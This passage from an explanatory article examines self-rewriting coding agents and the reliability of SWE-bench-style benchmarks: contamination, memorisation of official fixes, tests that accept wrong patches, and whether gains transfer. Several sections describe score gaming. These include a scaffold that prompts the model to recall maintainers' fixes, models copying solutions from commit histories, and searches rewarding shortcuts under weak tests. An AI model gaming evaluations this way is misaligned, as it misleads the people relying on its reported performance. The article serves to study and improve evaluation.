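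*Bad Genius* (2026) calls such patterns benchmark-wide shortcuts and tests for them by changing the test format while keeping the held-out tasks the same. If much of the gain disappears, the scaffold depended on the format. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a way to discourage these shortcuts during the search by mixing tasks from five benchmarks in every batch, so that a change has to work on all five.

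## What if the model has seen the answers or the tests are wrong?

A language model's training data may include a benchmark's tasks or their solutions, which researchers call contamination. Held-out tasks can reveal that a search has overfitted a scaffold to its selection set, but they can't reveal contamination, because the training data may include the held-out tasks too. Overfitting changes the scaffold during the search, whereas contamination is already in the model's frozen weights when the search begins, so the first agent has it as much as the last.

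### Why public repairs end up in training data

SWE-bench tasks come from repairs that popular projects had already published. Companies train models on public code and prefer recent copies, which for a project like Django include every old repair that nobody has since removed. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of training code. More than half of the official repairs were still present in the projects' code. Most of the repairs are from before 2023, while the training data of nearly every leading model runs to 2024 or later.

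Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was likely to be in models' training data. They added Polyglot partly because it is more obscure and so less likely to be in the data for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. They did not test whether the models had seen Polyglot. The DGM gained less on Polyglot than on SWE-bench, but the difference doesn't measure contamination, because the Polyglot agents used a different model and did a different kind of task.

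### What contamination does to selection

All versions of an agent share one model, so remembered repairs may add the same amount to every score. The ranking would then stay the same, but the DGM's random selection of parents would favor higher-scoring agents less strongly. Among agents without children, one that solves 40% of tasks is 2.3 times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 30%. If contamination adds 20 points to both scores, the ratio drops to 1.5.

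Contamination can also leave fewer tasks that separate good versions from bad ones. Suppose every version solves 40 of the 60 tasks from memory, so only the other 20 can show a difference. A version that solves three more of those 20 is 15 points better on new work, but its score is only 5 points higher. If versions have roughly an even chance of solving each of the 20 tasks, luck will often hide an improvement of that size.

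The worst case is a scaffold that scores higher because it helps the model recall known fixes. Suppose agent A has a tool that reproduces the reported bug and traces it through the code. Agent B instead gives the model the project's name and version and asks how the maintainers fixed the bug.

| Agent | 40 remembered tasks | 20 new tasks | Score on all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, traces the bug | 26 solved | 9 solved | 58% |
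| B, prompts recall | 34 solved | 5 solved | 65% |

The search would return B, although A solves 45% of new tasks and B only 25%. Someone checking B's code for hard-coded answers would find none, because the answers are in the model. A held-out set with the same share of remembered tasks would also favour B. SICA's formula could widen B's lead, since it rewards speed and recalling a repair is usually faster than working one out.

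### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed repair. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On issues from seven popular Python projects outside SWE-bench, the best result was 53%.

Some issues mention the right file, so Liang and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the issues that don't. Among these, an earlier release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the DGM's model, found the right file for 50% of Verified tasks but only 31% of mostly newer issues from the same projects. General knowledge of how Django organises its files should help about equally with both sets, so the gap suggests the model had memorised particular issues.

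A more direct test gave the models the lines just before each changed passage and asked them to continue the code. In 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks, depending on the model, the output exactly matched the official repair for at least one passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 12.1%. Some matches may be guesses, since a changed passage can be a single predictable line. The test also had no comparison group of new tasks.

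OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026 for two reasons: contamination and faulty tests. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new parameter, "edit_only", that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so its results don't show how common this memorization is.

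In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and note any correct details the model gave before it had seen them. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%.

To measure how much familiarity helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. They renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and reworded the issue and the code near the repair, without changing what the program does. Three models that attempted all 500 tasks scored 6.0 to 11.2 points lower. A fourth scored 14.4 points lower on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

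The disguise might also make code harder to understand, since it can turn a sensible name like "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite". To check this, Chen's group disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But on Verified, the model had lost about a quarter of its successes, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which noise could hide.

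When projects were disguised, more than 80% of the extra steps agents took went into exploring the code. A tool for navigating code may therefore help less on Verified, where the model already knows the projects, than in company code it doesn't know. A search guided by Verified scores could miss such a tool.

### Does contamination change the order of scaffolds?

A search depends on how scaffolds that share a model rank against each other, and data from Wu, He and colleagues can be used to roughly check that ranking. They flagged a task as contaminated if a statistical test indicated that the model had trained on the project and if the repair was still in the code when the model's training data ended. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they left 174 of the 500 Verified tasks unflagged.

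Six of the top ten leaderboard entries used this model with different scaffolds. They scored between 70.4% and 76.8% on all 500 tasks and between 62.1% and 70.1% on the 174, and they ranked in the same order on both except for one tie. Contamination therefore seems to have helped these scaffolds about equally, although the rankings agree partly because the 174 tasks are among the 500.

Part of the drop in scores comes from a harder mix of tasks rather than from memory. Tasks rated as one to four hours of work make up 14% of the unflagged tasks but only 8% of the full set. If the unflagged tasks had the same mix of difficulties as the full set, the top scaffold's score would fall from 76.8% to 73.9%, instead of to 70.1%.

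This is reassuring about comparisons between separately built scaffolds, but less so about a search, because trying 80 versions and keeping the highest scorer gives many more chances to find one that exploits the model's memory.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own repairs, so the tests can pass wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. It wrote tests for affected code that the existing tests never ran, then invented plausible wrong repairs and wrote tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 leaderboard agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. In one Django task, the official repair converts a database password to text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

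The share of wrong patches is uncertain. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found 12.75% and 7.8%. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the official fix, and corrected those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this count doesn't show how many valid patches the tests reject, so the true share of wrong patches could be below 19.8%. But the weakness is widespread. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites an audit that found at least one wrong but passing patch for 77% of Verified tasks.

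With weak tests, careless versions of the agent score as well as careful ones. Suppose a self-modification makes the agent check unusual inputs after it has fixed the reported example. Many of the patches this improves would have passed anyway, so the agent's score hardly rises. In SICA, it could even score lower than an agent that stops as soon as the example works, because the checks take time and money. Yu's group examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

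The stronger tests also changed the ranking. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place, while Live-SWE-agent moved from second to first. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes the agent as evolving while it works on a task, so changing its own tools doesn't necessarily make an agent careless. But Live-SWE-agent doesn't select versions of itself by benchmark score, so its result is weak evidence about the DGM. The leaderboard agents also use different models, and nobody seems to have applied the stronger tests to the versions within a single search.

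### Tests that reject right repairs

For its 2026 audit of Verified, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The tests for 35.5% of the 138 required a particular implementation, and those for another 18.8% checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Zhang and colleagues had chosen Verified for the DGM because they believed all of its tasks were solvable.

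An impossible task can't help rank versions, and it also misdirects the DGM's search, because o1 often bases its proposal on one of the parent's unsolved tasks. Suppose 10 of the 60 tasks are impossible. They make up a quarter of an agent's failures when it solves 20 tasks, and half when it solves 40. As the agents improve, a growing share of proposals is based on failures that no good change could fix.

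Overly strict tests also increase the effect of contamination on scores, because a model that has memorized the name "get_annotation" can pass where an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they were trained on, because the training data included details that the problem description leaves out. A self-modification that encourages recall would raise scores most on these tasks.

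### Answers in the task environment

An agent may also find the official repair while it works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories, the records of changes to the code. A search could accidentally reward this even if the agent never interferes with how it is measured. A tool for reading a file's history is useful to any developer, but if the history includes the official repair, the tool reveals the answer. The benchmark score would then greatly overstate how much the tool helps on unsolved bugs.

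*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check in which the issue's text or comments contained the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. A version of the agent that copies the solution gets the same credit as one that works out the repair.

### The replacements at the end of 2026

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-bench Pro to resist contamination. When they released it in 2025, leading models solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI tested models for recall of Pro tasks in early 2026, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

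The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

A model that scored 80.3% failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 of the 200. Where the model passed any of the others, it probably guessed or remembered what the tests required.

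The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that 15% to 24% of the benchmark's tasks are unsolvable as written. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 on Verified. Pro's tests are apparently no better than Verified's, although its tasks are harder. There is now a checked version, which *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites as SWE-Bench Pro Verified.

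Other benchmarks regularly add new tasks, so evaluators can choose only tasks written after a model's training data ends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench-Live, SWE-MERA and SWE-rebench. This approach suits self-rewriting agents because their model stays frozen, so tasks that are new to it at the start of a search remain new throughout. But if the model is replaced with a newer one, the same tasks may predate the end of its training data. Chen and colleagues also consider these benchmarks limited in size and in the kinds of issues they cover. The 110 tasks in their check, for example, came from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench. Tests taken from ordinary pull requests can also have the same faults as SWE-bench's tests.

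*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) instead has experts write original tasks, for which no public repair exists. OpenAI also recommends privately written tasks, though it acknowledges they take a lot of resources. Developers can also screen existing benchmarks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks Verified and Pro for signs of memorisation and leaves suspicious tasks out of its headline scores.

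### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run a self-rewriting search on tasks newer than its model's training data. The closest is *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), which reran the DGM and HGM using 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide the search. Deng and colleagues designed SWE-bench Pro to limit contamination, but that design doesn't ensure that the tasks are newer than the model's training data.

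*The Recall Trap* (2026) describes a related check on a scaffold that retrieves code for the model's prompt. If memory explained the effect of changing the retrieval method, the effect should have been larger in more popular projects, which models have probably seen more often. It was almost unrelated to popularity, but every project in Verified is popular. The paper says the decisive control would be a benchmark newer than the training data, and leaves that test to future work.

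Researchers could learn much of what they need without repeating a whole search. They could run the DGM's first and best agents on 100 new issues and on 100 old tasks that the search had not used, all from the same projects. At the DGM's prices, this would cost about $2,300. If the best agent led by 30 points on the old tasks but by 10 on the new ones, much of its gain probably depended on the model's memory. That 20-point difference would stand out from noise, but a 10-point difference might not. Researchers could also test this without new issues by running both agents on disguised copies of the old tasks.

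## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and new models?

Suppose a search has added three things to a scaffold: a rule about one Django module, a search tool that reads only Python files, and a check for empty patches, which the model often submits. The Django rule doesn't help on other tasks from the same benchmark. The search tool helps on those tasks, but not on a benchmark in other languages. The check for empty patches helps on both benchmarks, but not with a new model that never submits an empty patch.

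Transfer is the gain that an evolved agent keeps in a new setting without further search. A scaffold can lose its gain on new tasks of the same kind, on another benchmark, or with another model, so transfer needs a separate test for each. Many experiments change two of these at once, and then a lost gain could come from either change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfers

The main evidence on whether the DGM's gains carry over to new tasks of the same kind comes from Polyglot, where the gain shrank from 24 points on the selection tasks to about 14 on the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested other benchmarks and models more extensively. The table shows their results, with the two original gains for comparison. In the two rows where an agent changes benchmark, the model shown is the one that matches the starting agent's score.

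| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
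| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The most convincing result is that the SWE-bench agent solved 65 of the 225 Polyglot tasks (28.9%), only four fewer than the agent from the search that had used Polyglot. No Polyglot task had influenced the SWE-bench agent's search, which had apparently also used a different model. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of "general skill acquisition" rather than overfitting, which seems fair for this agent.

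The jump with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is larger but is weaker evidence that the gains carry over. If the agent ran on the usual 200 SWE-bench tasks, which had guided the search, only the model was new, and any fit to those tasks would still raise the agent's score. Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the starting scaffold, against 20.0% for its predecessor, even though it is the newer and stronger model. The starting scaffold was apparently limiting both models.

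The Polyglot agent lost nearly all of its gain when it ran on Claude models instead of o3-mini. With each Claude model, it solved about three more tasks than the starting agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that most of the improvement depended on o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements "generalize across FMs" (foundation models). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even the starting agent solved 32.0% of the tasks, more than the evolved agent did with o3-mini. The search may mainly have fixed problems that o3-mini had with the simple scaffold but Claude did not.

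This also makes the Polyglot agent's 24.5% on SWE-bench hard to interpret. The small gain could come from the change of benchmark, if skills learned on short exercises don't help much in large projects, or from the change of model. The agent was apparently running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with which it had gained only 1.3 points on Polyglot itself. Running the same agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini would help to separate the two explanations.

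Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on only the Python tasks in Polyglot and tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did slightly better on Python than an agent evolved on all six languages, and somewhat worse on the rest. It still clearly beat the starting agent on languages not used in the search, so most of its gains were not specific to Python.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine's transfers

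HGM's longer search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which left none for a test. Wang and colleagues therefore tested on SWE-bench Lite, which shares 93 of its 300 tasks with Verified. The other 207 come from the same original collection, so they are new tasks of the same kind. The starting agent solved 34.8% of these 207 tasks and the evolved agent solved 40.1%, both with GPT-5-mini.

The evolved agent gained 5.3 points on the 207 tasks and 8.2 points on Verified (from 53.2% to 61.4%), but on both sets it solved 15% more tasks than the starting agent. The gain in points may be smaller on the 207 because some of them can't be solved, which would limit how much any agent could improve. They probably include some of the unclear or unfair tasks that OpenAI left out of Verified.

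The published percentages also allow a check for overfitting. They imply that the starting agent solved 60 of the 93 shared tasks and the evolved agent solved 64, a gain of 4.3 points. If the evolved scaffold were fitted to Verified's particular tasks, it should have gained more on the shared tasks than on the new ones, but it gained slightly less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the evolved agent led by just 11 tasks on the 207 new ones, which could partly be chance.

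For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, with the same model. It solved 39.6% of the 207 tasks, one task fewer than HGM's agent. The agent found by the search therefore did about as well as a good human design on tasks the search had not used.

Wang and colleagues also tried HGM's agent with the larger GPT-5. It solved 47.8% of the 207 tasks and 57.0% of all 300. The best checked entry on the public leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3% and 56.7%. They base their claim of "human-level" agent design on this comparison, but the two entries use different models, so we can't tell from the scores which scaffold is better. They gave no score for the starting agent with GPT-5, so we also can't tell how much of the gain carried over to the new model. They caution that a high leaderboard score need not mean better general coding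 ability, because agents designed by people or by a search may overfit the benchmark.

### A search that never runs a test task

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* provides the most direct comparison of transfer so far. It introduces ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a method in which no candidate attempts a benchmark task during the search. Like a Gödel machine, ELITE decides whether to adopt a change without testing it on the work it is meant to improve, but it relies on a language model's judgement of the code instead of a proof.

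In each round, the model reads the scaffold's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then lists seven weaknesses and proposes a repair for each. Seven copies of the agent each make one repair, starting from the same parent. A script discards any version that contains no change, doesn't compile, can't load its tools or edits files outside the permitted area.

The agent next reads a summary of every surviving version and picks one to three to study in full. It looks for ideas that work together, overlap, conflict or remain unfinished. Then it returns to the parent's code and writes one new version that combines the compatible ideas. A second script checks basic operation, for example that each tool call gets a reply and that the agent eventually stops. If the new version passes, it becomes the next parent; otherwise the old parent stays. The search runs for ten rounds.

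In one round, one version of the agent started reporting a command's exit code, the number that shows whether the command succeeded. Another started reading output continuously so that long outputs would no longer make it time out. The researchers tested both on a command that prints 100,000 lines and then fails with code 7. The version that reported exit codes timed out, and the one that read continuously returned every line but no code. A version that merged the two changes returned every line and the code.

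These checks establish only that an agent works, not how well. In the run the researchers examined most closely, ELITE adopted five new versions in ten rounds, and the benchmark score fell after two of them. The search could not detect these drops, but the score still rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over the whole run.

### ELITE against the DGM and HGM

The study ran all three methods from the same simple starting agent. The DGM and HGM used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. The researchers then tested the final agents on those 60 tasks, on 50 from SWE-bench Verified (half from Django and half from Sphinx) and on 50 from Polyglot. In each run, the same model, either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.7-Plus, both rewrote the scaffold and solved the tasks. The table gives the final scores, with the gain over the starting agent in brackets.

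| Model and method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek, DGM | 86.7% (+26.7) | 63.3% (−0.7) | 62.7% (−1.3) |
| DeepSeek, HGM | 88.3% (+28.3) | 65.3% (+1.3) | 64.7% (+0.7) |
| DeepSeek, ELITE | 85.6% (+25.6) | 73.3% (+9.3) | 69.3% (+5.3) |
| Qwen, starting agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, DGM | 50.0% (+16.7) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 50.0% (0.0) |
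| Qwen, HGM | 48.3% (+15.0) | 54.0% (+6.0) | 58.0% (+8.0) |
| Qwen, ELITE | 45.6% (+12.3) | 56.7% (+8.7) | 61.3% (+11.3) |

With DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM improved greatly on Pro, the benchmark that guided them, but hardly at all on the other two. ELITE gained almost as much on Pro and also improved on the other two. An ELITE search cost about $8, compared with $45 for the DGM and $30 for HGM, because running test tasks is the largest expense.

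The DeepSeek scores are averages of three separate searches per method, and every ELITE agent beat every DGM and HGM agent on both benchmarks. ELITE's worst agent solved 72% of the Verified tasks, while the best of the six DGM and HGM agents solved 68%. On Polyglot, the figures are 68% and 66%. If all nine searches were equally good, the three ELITE agents would take the top three places on a given benchmark only one time in 84. ELITE's advantage on these particular tasks is therefore probably real, although it amounts to only a few tasks out of 50.

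With Qwen, the contrast is much weaker. HGM gained 15.0 points on Pro, 6.0 on Verified and 8.0 on Polyglot. The DGM gained 6.0 points on Verified but nothing on Polyglot. ELITE leads both on Verified by 2.7 points, little more than one task, and the researchers ran the DGM and HGM only once each with Qwen. So a search guided by scores can produce agents that improve on more than one benchmark.

The study also tested transfer between models by running each finished scaffold with the other model, without any further search. The scaffold that ELITE had evolved on DeepSeek did best of the three on every benchmark when run with Qwen. The one it had evolved on Qwen came first or second on each benchmark when run with DeepSeek.

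### Do uneven gains show overfitting?

In the DeepSeek results, the DGM gained 26.7 points where it had access to the scores and lost ground where it didn't. This looks like overfitting, but ELITE's gains were also uneven, even though it had no access to scores from any of the three benchmarks. It improved by 25.6 points on Pro and only 9.3 on Verified.

Pro evidently had more room for improvement from this starting agent. Its tasks require larger changes across more files, so a clumsy scaffold hurts performance more. Also, only 15 of the 60 Pro tasks come from Python projects, compared with all 50 Verified tasks. A better way to find and run tests in Go or JavaScript would raise the Pro score without helping on Verified's Django tasks, even if the agent had not been fitted to particular tasks.

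ELITE gives a rough idea of what general improvements look like. If the DGM's improvements had been like ELITE's, a gain of 26.7 points on Pro should have come with gains of about 10 on Verified and 5 or 6 on Polyglot. Instead, the DGM lost 0.7 points on Verified and 1.3 on Polyglot. Its improvements were narrower than ELITE's, and selection by Pro scores is an obvious possible cause.

However, the researchers' variants of ELITE weaken the case against scores. Each variant changes one part of the method and uses the same starting agent with DeepSeek. The table lists the gains in points.

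| Variant | Uses task scores? | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | No | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |
| One repair per round, no merging | No | +21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The model picks one of seven versions | No | +23.3 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| The model picks one by comparing pairs | No | +25.0 | +8.0 | −18.0 |
| Highest score on 30 Pro tasks picks one of seven | Yes | +31.7 | +6.0 | −2.0 |

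A large gain on one benchmark and none on another can arise without selection by score. The variant with one repair per round received no task scores, so it can't have been fitted to the Pro tasks. Yet it gained 21.7 points on Pro and nothing on the other two benchmarks, almost exactly the DGM's pattern. The variant that compared pairs of versions also received no scores, and it lost 18 points on Polyglot (nine of the 50 tasks).

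The fairest test of selection by score compares two variants that both choose one of seven versions. In one, the model reads the code and picks, while in the other, every version attempts 30 Pro tasks and the highest scorer is chosen. Choosing by score gave final results of 91.7% on Pro, 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot, compared with 83.3%, 68.0% and 64.0% when the model chose. Choosing by score therefore solved five more tasks on Pro, one more on Verified and one fewer on Polyglot. The gain was almost entirely on Pro, as we would expect from overfitting, but the agent did not become clearly worse on the other two benchmarks. Each variant ran only once, so even the five-task gain on Pro could be partly luck.

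ELITE also differs from its rivals in ways unrelated to scores. At the reported rates, an average DeepSeek search attempted about 80 edits with ELITE, 59 with HGM and 25 with the DGM. ELITE can also adopt several ideas in a single step. In the run examined most closely, the seven merged versions used the main idea of 25 of the 41 available repairs, though two of the versions failed the final check. An agent with more repairs is more likely to have some that help on Django or in a Rust exercise. Consistent with this explanation, the variants that kept only one repair per round mostly transferred less well than full ELITE.

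The people who developed ELITE ran the comparison and chose how long each method could search. They stopped the DGM after about 810 tests, roughly enough to try 13 agents on all 60 tasks, whereas the original DGM search produced 80 agents. However, five of the eight researchers also worked on HGM, so they are less likely to have implemented that method carelessly.

SWE-bench Pro has 671 public tasks that the searches did not use. If the DGM's agents also improved by about 27 points on those, they would have become better at Pro in general, but if the gain shrank sharply, they would have fitted themselves to the 60 selection tasks. At the study's prices, running the starting agent and one DGM agent on all 671 tasks would cost about $75. Testing on Verified and Polyglot can't settle this, because an agent could fail to improve there either because its gains are limited to Pro or because they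 are limited to the 60 tasks.

### Why a weak starting agent makes transfer easy

The DGM's original editor requires the model to rewrite a whole file to change one line. In a 2,000-line file, a slip in any of the other 1,999 lines can break tests that used to pass. The model can make the change with a shell command instead, but it doesn't always do so. An editor that replaces a single passage removes this problem for most models, whether the code is Django, a Go program or a company's private code.

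A search that starts from such an agent can therefore find improvements that transfer widely just by fixing obvious faults. Its success shows that those faults were general, but not that the search would keep finding general improvements once they were fixed, which is what matters for an agent meant to keep improving itself.

ELITE's starting agent is equally basic. Its editor also replaces whole files, its shell tool doesn't report exit codes, and every command opens a new shell session. In the run examined most closely, the first new version to pass the checks raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The researchers later tested the seven separate repairs from that round. Six of them reached between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, a gain of at least 16.7 points each. With the seventh, the agent solved only 3.3%. Finding a good repair therefore required no method of selection. The other four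 adopted versions together added only 5 points.

One of the seven repairs made the scaffold better at recognising tool calls. The starting agent ignored a command if the model wrote it without the expected tags, and the repaired version could read it. This helps a lot on any benchmark if the model often omits the tags, but not at all if it always includes them. That sort of difference may explain the DGM's uneven results with o3-mini and Claude on Polyglot.

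A repair also carries over only to tasks where the fault was hurting the agent's performance, so a weak start makes broad transfer easier but doesn't guarantee it. With DeepSeek, the starting agent already solved 64% of the Verified tasks, and the DGM's repairs did not raise that score. Whatever had held the agent back on Pro apparently had little effect on Django and Sphinx.

A starting agent can improve without any search. For HGM's longer run, Wang and colleagues deleted the agent's file-editing tool, leaving only the command line, and raised the time limit from one hour to five. The original agent had solved 40% of 60 Verified tasks, and the altered one solved 53.2% of all 500. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but these changes seem to have achieved much of what a search from the weaker agent would have. HGM then gained 8.2 points from the stronger agent with 8,000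 tests, compared with an earlier gain of 16.7 points from the weaker agent with 800 tests on a smaller set of tasks.

### Transfer from stronger starts

ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold built by people, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Over ten rounds, it raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3% on the 60 Pro tasks, from 70.0% to 78.0% on the Verified tasks and from 72.0% to 78.0% on the Polyglot tasks. The gain on Pro was less than half of what ELITE had achieved with DeepSeek from the basic agent, but the gains on the other two benchmarks were about as large.

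This is the best available sign that self-modification can find general improvements to a scaffold that is already good. But it is one run, and the gains are four tasks on Verified and three on Polyglot. The researchers did not run the DGM or HGM from the same starting scaffold, so the experiment does not show how well the gains from a score-guided search would transfer from that start.

Liu and colleagues report transfer results for the Mendel Gödel Machine, which gives HGM's editor better evidence about failures. On Polyglot, their agent scored 93.2% on the selection tasks and apparently 93.3% on all 225, so its performance did not drop on new exercises of the same kind. They then tested the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repairs to projects in nine languages.

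| Agent evolved on Polyglot | Polyglot (selection tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| HGM | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

HGM's agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but did slightly worse than the starting agent on Pro and slightly better on Multilingual. The Mendel agent gained 42 points on Polyglot, 10 on Pro and 13 on Multilingual. Both searches selected their agents by scores on the same Polyglot tasks, so selection by score can't explain why only the Mendel agent transferred. The quality of the edits probably mattered more. However, HGM's loss on Pro is small enough to be chance.

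Liu and colleagues also tested the scaffolds evolved on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with different models. With the original model, the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting agent solved 68.3% of the tasks. HGM's scaffold gained 5.0 points and Mendel's gained 10.0. They then ran the same 60 tasks with two DeepSeek models in the same scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HGM's scaffold gained 10.0 points and Mendel's gained 16.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HGM's gained 25.0 and Mendel's gained 30.0.

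The starting scaffold was strong with Qwen but weak with the new models. In it, V4-Flash solved only 50.0% of the tasks and V4-Pro only 45.0%, both far below the much smaller Qwen model. Something in the scaffold was holding the new models back, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the DGM's first agent. The scaffolds that came from it may have seemed to work even better with the new models because a repair that had helped Qwen only a little removed a serious obstacle for them. A high starting score with one model is poor evidence that a scaffold is good. The experiment also used the same tasks that had guided the search, so it tests only the change of model.

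A comparison with a mature scaffold on the same model avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on how bad the starting agent was. HGM's agent and SWE-agent were one task apart on the 207 Lite tasks. Razzhigaev and colleagues found similar parity for Ouroboros, which changes its own code through reviewed edits rather than benchmark selection. It came within 1.2 points of Codex on SWE-bench Pro. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and other tools, it scored 78.2% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 78.8% with the same model. In these comparisons, self-modification has so far brought scaffolds to about the level of good human designs on tasks they were not selected on, but not clearly beyond it.

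## Does pressure on the score build up over generations?

A self-rewriting agent is scored on the same benchmark in every generation. Each round of selection starts from code already selected for its score, so a small mismatch between the score and the utility, which is what the rewriting is meant to improve, could grow over generations.

### Goodhart's law

This worry is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Zhang and colleagues quote a better-known version from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law.

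*Regressional* Goodhart can occur whenever the score is an imperfect measure of ability. A search that picks the highest-scoring agent tends to pick one whose score has a large error in its favor. That error may be luck, as in the winner's curse, or a prompt that happens to suit Django in a test made up mostly of Django tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, but it is fairly mild, because the winner is still better on average than an agent chosen at random, even though it falls short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form to correct, because anyone who knows roughly how large the errors are can lower their estimate of the winner's ability accordingly.

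In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks utility over the usual range but not at the extremes. Among agents that solve 20% to 50% of SWE-bench Verified, a higher score mostly means better repairs. Near the top, many of the remaining tasks have faulty tests, which an agent can pass only by guessing or remembering what they require. A rise from 80% to 85% may therefore mean something different from a rise from 40% to 45%.

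*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it was supposed to reflect. Good coding agents seldom submit empty patches, so having few of them is normally a sign of skill. A rule that forces the model to submit something will reduce the number of empty patches without fixing any more bugs.

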